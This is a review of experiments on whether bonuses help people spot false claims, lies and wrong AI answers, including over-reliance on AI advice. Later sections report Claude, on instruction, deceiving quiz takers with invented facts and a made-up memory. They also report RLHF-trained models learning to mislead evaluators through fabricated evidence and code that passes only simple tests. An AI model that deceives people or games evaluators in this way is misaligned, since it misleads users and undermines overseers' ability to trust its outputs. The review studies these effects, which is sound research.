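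The answer key relied on research findings that may be wrong or out of date. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about falling numbers of undocumented migrants had been true some years earlier but no longer matched the trend. This problem affects the accuracy figures but not the bias measure, which compares liberals' and conservatives' answers to the same messages.

### Science posts that people could look up

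In the experiments with trivia and political claims, participants were supposed to rely on their own knowledge. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) let participants leave the page and search the internet. Each participant judged the scientific validity of a single Facebook post about climate change, the coronavirus pandemic or health. Those in the bonus groups could double their 70 pence fee by judging the post correctly.

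The first experiment, with 2,384 people in the analysis, used posts from a mixture of trusted, distrusted and unknown sources. The bonus raised the share of correct verdicts from 78.2% to 80.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it significantly improved a finer score that also gave credit for being confident when right. The second experiment, with 3,003 people, used only sources that most participants had never heard of. A bonus of less than a pound raised the share of correct verdicts from 64.6% to 71.2%, the largest improvement in any of these experiments on unmarked claims.

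The bonus probably added little in the first experiment because people could already use the source as a guide with little effort. Two of the posts described the same scientific article in similar words, yet 91% of people who saw the BBC News version judged it correctly, compared with 77% for the *Daily Mail* version. When the sources were unfamiliar, people had to work harder to check whether a post was sound, and a bonus gave them a reason to do so. The median time they spent on the post rose from 33 to 48 seconds.

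Panizza and colleagues also tested a pop-up with advice from professional fact-checkers to look for information on other websites ("lateral reading") and scan the search results before clicking on one ("click restraint"). The pop-up increased the use of these techniques more than the bonus did, but it raised the share of correct verdicts only to 66.2%, which was not a significant improvement. Searching therefore can't explain most of the bonus's effect. People with a bonus may have read the post itself more carefully or thought harder about what they found.

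Timing was not an issue in this experiment or in the ones on political news because participants could still see the claim when they decided. Unlike the listeners in the crime-report task, they could go back over it with the bonus in mind. Even a late bonus may therefore help when people can recheck the material, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments varied the bonus's timing. There were also only 15 posts across both experiments, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results.

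### Judging whether someone is lying

People who try to spot liars usually have only a person's words and manner to go on, and they do little better than chance. *Lie to my face* (Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether paying them helps. Forty people sat face to face in pairs. One partner heard one of two words through earphones and said either that word or the alternative, and the other partner judged whether this was a lie. The judges caught 50.4% of the lies without payment and 46.8% when paid about 24 US cents for each correct judgement, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment is a weak test because the liars also earned more for deceiving their partners in the paid rounds, and these rounds always came second. It showed no benefit from payment, though, and Shuster and colleagues cite earlier findings that motivation can even make lie detection worse.

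Telling judges why a speaker might lie improves their accuracy much more than a bonus does. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) filmed 32 students describing a school course they had loved or hated. Each student had an incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, because the wrong choice meant another 15 minutes of watching a clock. All 32 followed the incentive. Judges were right 58% of the time when they saw only the description, 97% when they saw only the incentive, and 99% when they saw both.

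But in another experiment, judges saw the incentive and then a silent video of the student talking, and their accuracy fell to 76%. The video was useless by itself (51% accuracy), yet judges let it override the incentive, an almost perfect cue.

Suspicion can also make people use a cue they have already noticed. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people a woman's account of an attempted sexual assault by a colleague, in a richly detailed version or one of two sparser ones. Readers with no further information judged the account true 82% to 88% of the time, whichever version they read. Others first learned that the man accused her of wanting revenge for his promotion. They believed the detailed version just as often (88%), but the sparser ones only 59% and 52% of the time. All groups had rated the detailed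 version as richer, but only the suspicious readers used this in their verdict. Schemmel and colleagues invented the account, so the experiment doesn't show whether suspicion made people more accurate. In real cases, suspicion could also lead people to disbelieve honest witnesses whose accounts are brief.

### Very large stakes

Bonuses of a few euros or dollars may be too small to show what people can do when they really try. In 2019, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for *Cognitive Biases*, offering some students $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income. None of the tasks involved believing another person's claims, but the results bear on how far effort can correct an error of judgement.

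The students worked on four well-known kinds of problem:

- Base rates: working out how likely a patient is to be ill after a positive test, when the illness is rare.
- Anchoring: estimating a quantity without being swayed by an arbitrary number.
- Wason selection task: choosing which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.
- Cognitive Reflection Test: answering questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10.

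The very large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but it significantly improved their answers only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share correct rose from 38% to 48%. On the abstract version of the base-rate problem, which gave the numbers as percentages, the share correct was 11% with the small bonus and 8% with the large one. Researchers and graduate-level students surveyed by Enke and colleagues predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter.

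Enke and colleagues infer that effort can stop people from giving the first answer that comes to mind, but doesn't help when they don't know the right method. Anyone who checks the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question can see that it is wrong. Someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result may spend an extra two minutes on the numbers without getting any further. The evidence against an improvement is strong for the abstract problems, where the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points. It is weaker for more familiar versions of the same problems, such as checking the ages of drinkers in a bar, where gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible.

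### Does money need something to work with?

The table compares the share of correct answers in the experiments on unmarked claims and lies. The figures for Shuster and colleagues cover only lies, and those for Stein and colleagues are based on an assumed even split between welcome and unwelcome messages.

| Experiment | What people could use | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckmann and Unkelbach, up to 12 euros | A little general knowledge | 52.5% | 52.1% |
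| Shuster and colleagues | The speaker's face and voice | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Stein and colleagues, $1.50 per answer | Beliefs about related topics | 56% | 59% |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | Political knowledge and names of sources | 65% | 69% |
| Panizza and colleagues, first experiment | Some familiar sources and the internet | 78% | 80% |
| Second experiment | The internet | 65% | 71% |

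Bonuses made no difference where unpaid people were close to guessing, and they helped most where people could look things up. This fits the idea that motivation needs ability. So does the crime-report task, where the speaker's voice gave listeners a perfect cue. A bonus also helps only if people would otherwise neglect the cue. Panizza and colleagues' participants used well-known sources even without a bonus, so a bonus had less room to improve their judgments.

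Knowledge mattered similarly in the 2020 experiments by Brashier and colleagues. Judging a claim's truth on first reading kept repetition from making it seem truer, but only for people who knew the relevant facts. The researchers offered no money, so their result supports the claim about ability more than the claim about bonuses.

Several other results fit poorly with the idea that people need both a motive and a tool. If they did, giving them both should help more than the sum of the separate benefits. Panizza and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. The bonus alone raised the share of correct verdicts by 6.6 percentage points, the pop-up alone by 1.6, and the two together by 8.3, almost exactly the sum. Perhaps the pop-up was too brief to teach anyone a skill, but the experiment found no sign that the effects of money and advice depend on each other.

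In Rathje and colleagues' study, the bonus led people to accept more true headlines but not to reject more false ones. If it had made them draw on their knowledge, it should have done both. It seems more likely that they had been reluctant to credit the other side and that the bonus outweighed this reluctance. If so, money can work by countering a competing motive, without making anyone search their memory or think harder.

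The new political claims are a milder problem. Bonuses reduced partisan bias by a fifth to a third even though people had little to check the claims against. But some participants could have looked up the answers, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, or guessed what a social scientist would say.

Explaining the results by ability also risks circular reasoning, because one can say that people lacked the ability whenever a bonus fails and had it whenever a bonus works. To avoid this, researchers have to measure ability separately and test whether money helps able people more. Three of these teams made such comparisons. Rathje and colleagues found that the bonus's effect did not differ significantly between people with more and less political knowledge, or between those who did well and badly on a short reasoning test. According to Nieman Lab, analytic thinkers in Brashier and Rand's experiments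 were no better than others at using the bonus to resist the effect of repetition. Enke and colleagues found no robust differences by university grades or intelligence test scores.

These null results are not decisive. Rathje and colleagues warn that even their large sample was somewhat too small for such comparisons, and a general reasoning test is a poor measure of whether someone knows a specific fact, such as where Angel Falls is. A better test would first find out which facts each person knows, as Brashier and colleagues did in 2020, and then offer people money for judging claims about facts they know and facts they don't.

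## Do bonuses make people better at checking AI answers?

Bonuses sometimes make people better at checking AI answers. In several experiments, researchers varied pay while an AI supplied answers, some or nearly all of which were wrong. Extra money led people to reject more of the wrong answers in some experiments and made no difference in others. In the experiments that also compared people with and without AI advice, wrong advice still made people do worse despite the bonus. Participants in every experiment seem to have known about the money before they started, so late announcements don't explain why bonuses sometimes failed.

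Over-reliance means following an AI's wrong answer and so doing worse than one would have done alone. Some researchers count only how many wrong answers people accept. That count is easier to collect but less informative, because a person who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake without help.

### Fact-checkers and data checkers

The experiment closest to a professional rater's work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited through Prolific judged whether single sentences written by Google's AI, Gemini, were accurate. They could search the internet, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

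The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of them, fewer than people got right on their own, so deferring to it could make raters less accurate. Raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

Without help from the AI, raters judged 67.3% of the sentences correctly with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and quotations scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8% without the bonus and slightly less with it.

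The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters with the harder sentences: their accuracy on those the AI fact-checker got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. These raters never saw the fact-checker's verdicts, so the gain can't have come from resisting bad advice. The gain is also barely significant (p = 0.049) and is one of many comparisons. The published averages imply that these raters' accuracy on the other sentences fell by about one percentage point.

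Raters who saw the AI's verdicts continued to over-rely on them. Without a bonus, they judged 86% of the sentences correctly when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, they judged only about 45% correctly, estimated from the published averages, compared with 61.4% for unassisted raters. There is no sign that a bonus reduced this harm. With a bonus, seeing a wrong verdict cut the odds of a correct judgement to about a third of those for unassisted raters with the same bonus. Without one, it cut them to a little under half, though the difference could be chance.

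One reason may be that the bonus was hard to get. Raters completed about 14 sentences an hour. Someone who is right two-thirds of the time has only about a one-in-ten chance of getting at least 12 out of 14 right, as the 80% rule would require, compared with about a one-in-three chance of getting at least five out of six. The real odds were probably better, because the raters also judged some easier sentences that the main analysis leaves out. Still, many people may have concluded that extra care would not earn them the money, although they did respond to the bonus by working more slowly.

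Practice seems to have helped more than the bonus. In a later round, when many raters had done similar work before, unassisted accuracy on the same 280 sentences was 74.1%. But raters in that round who saw all of the AI's output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored only 70.0%. So the verdicts could still mislead more skilled raters, and could lower their accuracy further because it started higher.

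*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus on far more people. Its 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

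Just before starting, half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee. The bonus offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many wrong suggestions people accepted. People offered the bonus made slightly more corrections, but some of these replaced figures that were already right.

Beck and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. If one person in ten wins 75 pence, the offer is worth 7.5 pence on average, or less than a penny per table. People also seem to have missed some errors because they lacked knowledge. They caught 82% of the suggestions with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% when they had to understand the rules about which emissions count. A motivated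 person could have reread the rules at the bottom of every screen, but apparently few people gained much by doing so.

### An experiment in which higher pay helped

The idea that money reduces over-reliance draws heavily on an earlier maze experiment. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 114 people to find the right exit from large mazes, with an AI suggesting an answer for each. Each correct answer paid one cent in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. They received feedback during practice but not during the task.

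The explanation was that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Several related experiments supported this. People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance because people could see where it went through a wall. A written list of turns, which is tedious to follow, did not help. In the experiment that tested both, highlighting had a larger effect than the 50-cent bonus.

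The evidence on money is more limited than it looks. According to the description of the design, each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate of pay, and everyone worked at both rates. Someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may hardly try for one cent, and someone who starts at one cent may save their energy for later. The experiment therefore shows that people work harder for the better-paid half of a job, but not that a bonus improves their work overall.

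In a small side experiment, the AI's path turned blue wherever it continued beyond a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, even though they had no bonus. The blue line worked much like the marks on false statements in the crime-report task, but listeners in that task did not use the marks perfectly. People could see the blue line while choosing, so they did not have to remember it. With only 15 people, the true acceptance rate could be somewhat above zero.

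### When the AI gives wrong answers to quiz questions

In two newer sets of experiments, participants answered questions themselves and could use an AI for help. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. Participants could open a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. The chatbot was unavailable for one puzzle, which appeared at a random point.

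In the third experiment, with 450 people, the researchers combined money with feedback. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The other participants got neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
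| Puzzles solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles for which people opened the chatbot. In these rows, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, which is good evidence of better judgement and not just greater suspicion. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2.

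Even so, the harm from wrong advice did not shrink. Without the bonus and feedback, people solved about 12 percentage points fewer puzzles when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. With the bonus and feedback, the gap was about 19 points. The bonus and feedback improved performance in every condition, and at least as much when no AI was available. The figures without AI are less precise because they rest on one puzzle per person, but even the low end of the published interval, 57.7%, is well above 45.5%.

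Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback to the same people, so we cannot tell from their experiment which one helped. Feedback may have mattered a great deal. In Enke and colleagues' experiment, even a very large reward increased the share of correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test by only 10 percentage points. In Shaw and Nave's, 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback increased it by 22 points among people working without the AI. The comparison is rough, because Enke and colleagues compared a large reward with a small one and tested different people. But people who learn that they were wrong to trust an obvious answer or the chatbot have good reason to be more suspicious the next time.

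In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could also decline to answer, so the researchers could see whether the AI's advice led people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

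In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while saying "I don't know" cost nothing. In Study 2 (812 people), they read this rule once, before the questions. In Study 3 (843 people), a reminder appeared with every question. In both studies, people had to ask for the AI's advice. In Study 4 (853 people), the reminders remained and the advice appeared automatically.

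| | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 28% | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3, no AI | 28% | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4, no AI | 27% | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

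In all three experiments, stakes raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice by five to seven percentage points. Because the effect was consistent, this is some of the best evidence that money alone can reduce reliance on wrong answers. Stakes did not improve accuracy without the AI in Studies 3 and 4, so the money more likely made people prefer their own answers to the AI's than helped them remember the films. People also asked for advice less often when they had money at stake (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3).

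But the remaining harm was large. In Study 4, among people with stakes, those who saw the AI's answers were right half as often as those who did not. Those who saw the answers were wrong on about 79% of the questions, down from 92% without stakes. Under the payment rule, they would lose an average of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI advice and nothing for someone who declined every question.

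Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI's advice to weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no such interaction in any of the three experiments. Stakes raised that willingness a little or not at all, and advice lowered it drastically with or without stakes. In Study 2, people with access to advice were also far more confident, so they had little reason to decline a question, even when a mistake cost money. Their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 without stakes and 73.5 with them, compared with 29.6 and 37.7 for people with no access.

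These experiments cannot show whether stakes made people better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI gave hardly any good advice. Rejecting all of its advice would have been the right policy here, but a mistake in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where the chatbot was often right.

### Relying less without doing better

Paying people to think for themselves can greatly reduce their use of an AI without making them more accurate. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had 180 people identify the subjects of up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. For each one, they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own from 16 categories. Everyone could earn up to £1.80, but under different rules:

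- Standard pay: 6 pence for any correct answer.
- Bonus on every photograph: 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 3 pence if the person had chosen it independently.
- Targeted bonus: 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 pence for an independent one, but only on photographs where the AI was unsure.

With standard pay, people accepted the AI's answer 50.5% of the time. This rate fell to 13.0% with a bonus on every photograph and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively.

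Part of the fall in reliance was only apparent. People could see the AI's answer before deciding to work alone, so they could collect the bonus by choosing "independently" and then entering the AI's answer. Some participants said they did this. The rate of such copying was 45.4% with a bonus on every photograph, 31.8% with the targeted bonus, and 17.3% under standard pay.

Holstein and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one reduced it. Both differences are about 0.1 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that should give a t-statistic (the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty) of about 0.5, far below the 2 or so needed for significance. The printed values are 5 and 6, probably because the statistical weighting treated the sample as much larger than it was. The targeted bonus looks most promising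 for photographs that people usually identify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57.3% instead of 49.9%, but even that difference could be chance by the same calculation. The drop in reliance is so large that it remains clearly significant when recalculated this way.

Pay for performance can also make people rely on an algorithm more. In Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, almost 1,500 people estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. Those paid for their own performance or for beating others spent longer on the task and relied more on the advice than those on fixed pay. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the same work, contrasts this with experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), in which incentives seemed to encourage unproductive effort when people should have used the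 algorithm.

So a change in how much people rely on the AI doesn't by itself show that they are checking better. A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to use whichever source they think is more likely to be right. If they are wrong about which source that is, the bonus may have no effect or may even lead them to rely more on the less accurate one.

### Why do the results differ?

The table lists the experiments that measured responses to wrong AI answers or the use of AI advice under different pay. It omits the price-estimation experiment, whose main result was greater reliance on advice in general.

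| Experiment | Task | Bonus | When announced | Feedback during the task | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking AI sentences | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | Apparently in the opening tutorial | None reported | No reduction |
| Beck and colleagues | Checking figures in tables | £0.75 for the top 10% | Just before the task | None reported | No meaningful change |
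| Vasconcelos | Finding the exit of a maze | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per answer | Presumably before each half | None | Reduced |
| Shaw and Nave | Puzzles with tempting answers | 20 cents and a lottery entry per answer | Presumably before the task | After every answer | Rejection rose from 20.0% to 42.3% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | Film details | Plus or minus 10 cents per answer | Once, before the task | None reported | Reduced: correct answers rose from 10% to 17% |
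| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 3 and 4 | Film details | Plus or minus 10 cents per answer | With every question | None reported | Reduced: correct answers rose from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% |
| Holstein and colleagues | Identifying distorted photographs | 3 or 6 pence for independent correct answers | Before the task and with each photograph | None reported | Much less use of AI, little change in accuracy |

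Timing doesn't explain why some bonuses worked and others didn't, because both kinds were announced in advance. Nobody compared an early bonus with a late one. Knowing about the money beforehand may have been necessary in the crime-report task, but it isn't enough to make people better at checking an AI's answers.

The change from one announcement to repeated reminders in the film experiments comes closest to testing timing. With reminders, stakes made people with AI advice somewhat more willing to say "I don't know". But Marcoccia and colleagues also stopped asking for confidence ratings at that point, because the ratings might have encouraged guessing. The reminders may therefore not be the cause. Correct answers increased by about as much without reminders as with them. As with the science posts, timing may matter less here because the AI's answer is usually still on the screen.

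How people earned the money fits the results better. All three teams that paid for each correct answer, with no condition about working alone, found that people resisted wrong advice more. The two that offered one prize for reaching a high standard did not find this. This may be because payment per answer gives people a reason to check each answer, while a prize gives little reason to anyone who expects to miss it. But the tasks also differed, and the tournament in the price-estimation experiment did change behaviour, so the form of payment can't be the whole explanation.

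The sheer size of the bonus is a poor predictor. Ten cents per answer had an effect, while an hour's pay did not.

A simple model from Holstein and colleagues shows why size may matter less than one would expect. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. A person expects to be right with probability P<sub>H</sub> by working alone, and the AI is right with probability P<sub>AI</sub>. Working alone costs effort worth λ. It pays to work alone only if

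(P<sub>H</sub> − P<sub>AI</sub>) × (γ + β) > λ

The left side is the person's advantage over the AI multiplied by what is at stake. If someone would be right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, and a correct answer pays 6 pence with no penalty for a wrong one, working alone earns an extra 0.6 pence on average. Many people would reasonably decide that this is not worth ten seconds of studying a blurred photograph. Raising the reward to 60 pence increases the average gain to 6 pence.

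But if people think the AI is at least as good as they are, the left side is zero or negative, and no reward makes working alone worthwhile. The model assumes that people know both probabilities, but in practice they have to guess, and a fluent answer may lead them to overestimate the AI's. This would explain why money increased reliance on the algorithm in the price-estimation task, and why many people kept following the AI's wrong answers about films even when doing so left them worse off.

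In the model, a bonus increases the value of being right, while feedback can correct a person's estimate of how often the AI is right. Late bonuses and fact-checks differ in the same way, since one supplies a motive and the other supplies information. This difference may explain why the biggest improvement came in the experiment that provided both a bonus and feedback. Feedback is not essential, though, since people in the maze and film experiments received none during the task and still accepted fewer wrong answers.

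The model leaves out an option that matters for raters, which is to check an answer instead of accepting it or starting from scratch. Some answers are much easier to check than others. A rater can see whether a maze path crosses a wall, but may read several websites about an uncertain factual claim and still not know whether it is true. This difference could explain why the bonus failed in fact-checking, and it fits the results on emissions tables, where people caught simple misreadings far more often than errors about the rules. It explains the film experiments less well, because stakes helped there even though people had no easy way to check the AI's answer within the task. A vague memory of the film may have been enough to make some of them doubt the answer.

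Beck and colleagues also found evidence that people's beliefs about an AI are hard to shift without feedback. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. Nobody told the first group that they had seen errors, and they went on to accept about as many wrong suggestions as the other group.

People's existing attitudes did predict their performance. Those who had expressed more negative views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The survey covered fewer than half of the participants, and the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes as they did the bonus. Sceptical people may differ in other ways that make them careful checkers, so teaching someone to distrust AI might not have the same benefit.

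## Do bonuses protect people from an AI that argues for a false answer?

A bonus for correct answers doesn't stop an AI from talking people into wrong ones. In the main experiment on this question, people taking a quiz for a prize chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when an AI argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when a paid human did. Every quiz taker could win a prize, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bonus protected them, if at all. Hearing a second AI argue the other side seems to help people somewhat, though nobody has compared its benefit with that of a bonus.

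### A quiz with a persuasive partner

Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific in February 2025 for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Of the participants, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader about each question, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers privately instructed the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. They were not allowed to look anything up.

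Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" had no written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

One trivia question asked whether Darwin's ship was called the *Beagle*. Claude argued for the false answer by telling a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS *Endeavour*, that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, and that it remembered this from a history of science class. The researchers had told Claude that this was a game in which lying was acceptable and that it must never reveal its role. The experiment therefore shows how well Claude could mislead people when instructed to, not how often it would do so unprompted.

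| | Followed to the right answer | Followed to the wrong answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so they would have chosen many of the wrong answers without any persuasion, and the 45.7% overstates Claude's influence. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Claude's arguments for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for a person's arguments.

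The forecasts make these figures harder to interpret, because nobody knew the right answers at the time. To measure how often people followed the persuader, the researchers treated a continuation of the recent trend as the right answer. On the remaining questions, people followed Claude to the wrong answer 40.0% of the time and human persuaders 28.2% of the time. Their accuracy on those questions was about 19 points lower with Claude than alone, and about 9 points lower with a human persuader.

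Claude argued for each side about equally often, so its help and harm nearly cancelled out. Averaging the two accuracy figures gives about 69%, almost the same as for people working alone. But people who talked to Claude were more confident in their answers, averaging 79% compared with 67% for those working alone.

People seem to have followed Claude to more wrong answers mainly because they were readier to follow it whether it was right or wrong. They were only slightly worse at telling right arguments from wrong ones with Claude than with a human. These conclusions come from a rough signal detection calculation using group averages, in which following a right argument counts as a hit and following a wrong one as a false alarm. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with a human, and the threshold for following an argument (c) was about −0.55 with Claude and −0.33 with a human.

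### What the prize can and cannot show

Quiz takers earned £5 for taking part. The 50 most accurate of the 708 who had a partner won another £10, as did the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders won the same amount. A quiz taker with a partner had about a one-in-14 chance of winning, which made the prize worth an average of 7 pence per question. People working alone had twice that chance, which is a small flaw in the design because it gave them slightly more reason to try hard.

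The study had no comparison group that faced the same persuaders without a bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus prevented many errors or none. Marcoccia and colleagues varied the stakes and found that money reduced the harm from wrong AI advice but didn't eliminate it. However, their AI was mistaken and wasn't trying to win an argument.

Liu and colleagues offered the human persuaders a prize because earlier comparisons had often used unmotivated people, which might have made AI look more persuasive than it was. Claude was still more persuasive than the people competing for the prize. However, they averaged only 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70, and a professional salesperson or trained debater might have done better.

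### A second model, and growing resistance

In a second study, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8% when DeepSeek argued for wrong answers and rose to 83.6% when it argued for right ones.

This study had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, using only the question types that both studies used. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 28.2% of the time with humans. DeepSeek was not clearly more persuasive than humans when arguing for the right answer. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

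Both models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, which would take it from roughly 53% to 39% over ten questions. The share did not fall significantly when Claude argued for the right answer, and human persuaders lost no influence in either case.

Some quiz takers seem to have noticed when the AI was wrong. They remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and they followed its advice, good or bad, 72.6% of the time before such an episode and 60.5% afterwards. A similar episode with a human persuader made no difference. The researchers revealed the correct answers only at the end, so people must have relied on what they already knew. Learning this way would be harder on questions where the AI knows far more than they do.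 The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who hold firm against an AI may differ from the rest.

### Confident language

Claude's wording may explain part of its advantage. It used more words like "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, and fewer like "maybe" and "probably". In a statistical model that included five features of the chats, only the frequency of words like "absolutely" accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage, about 1.4 of 7.9 percentage points.

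That is under a fifth of the difference, and the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not assign confident wording at random, so something else that accompanies it could be responsible. DeepSeek used these words even more than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Quiz takers usually recognised the AI (91% of those paired with Claude said afterwards that their partner had been an AI), so its success didn't depend on passing as human.

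### How training on approval can reward persuasive errors

Claude misled quiz takers because the researchers told it to. Ordinary training could also make a model misleading without anyone intending it, which is more troubling. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers. The developers then train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its answers score highly.

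The ratings measure whether an answer looks right to the rater, who may be tired, hurried or lack the knowledge to judge it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's answers are correct, and that raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Total approval is 65%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and raters approve 60% of them, total approval rises to 75%, though no more answers are correct. If raters still approved only 40% of wrong answers, the model would have to get 70% of its answers right to reach the same approval. On hard questions, making wrong answers more convincing may be easier than getting more answers right, and the training rewards both equally.

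Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks and small language models of the time. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, which included running it on their own test cases if they wished.

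The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after training. It covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval of answers on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

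Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators thought of, even when it failed many others.

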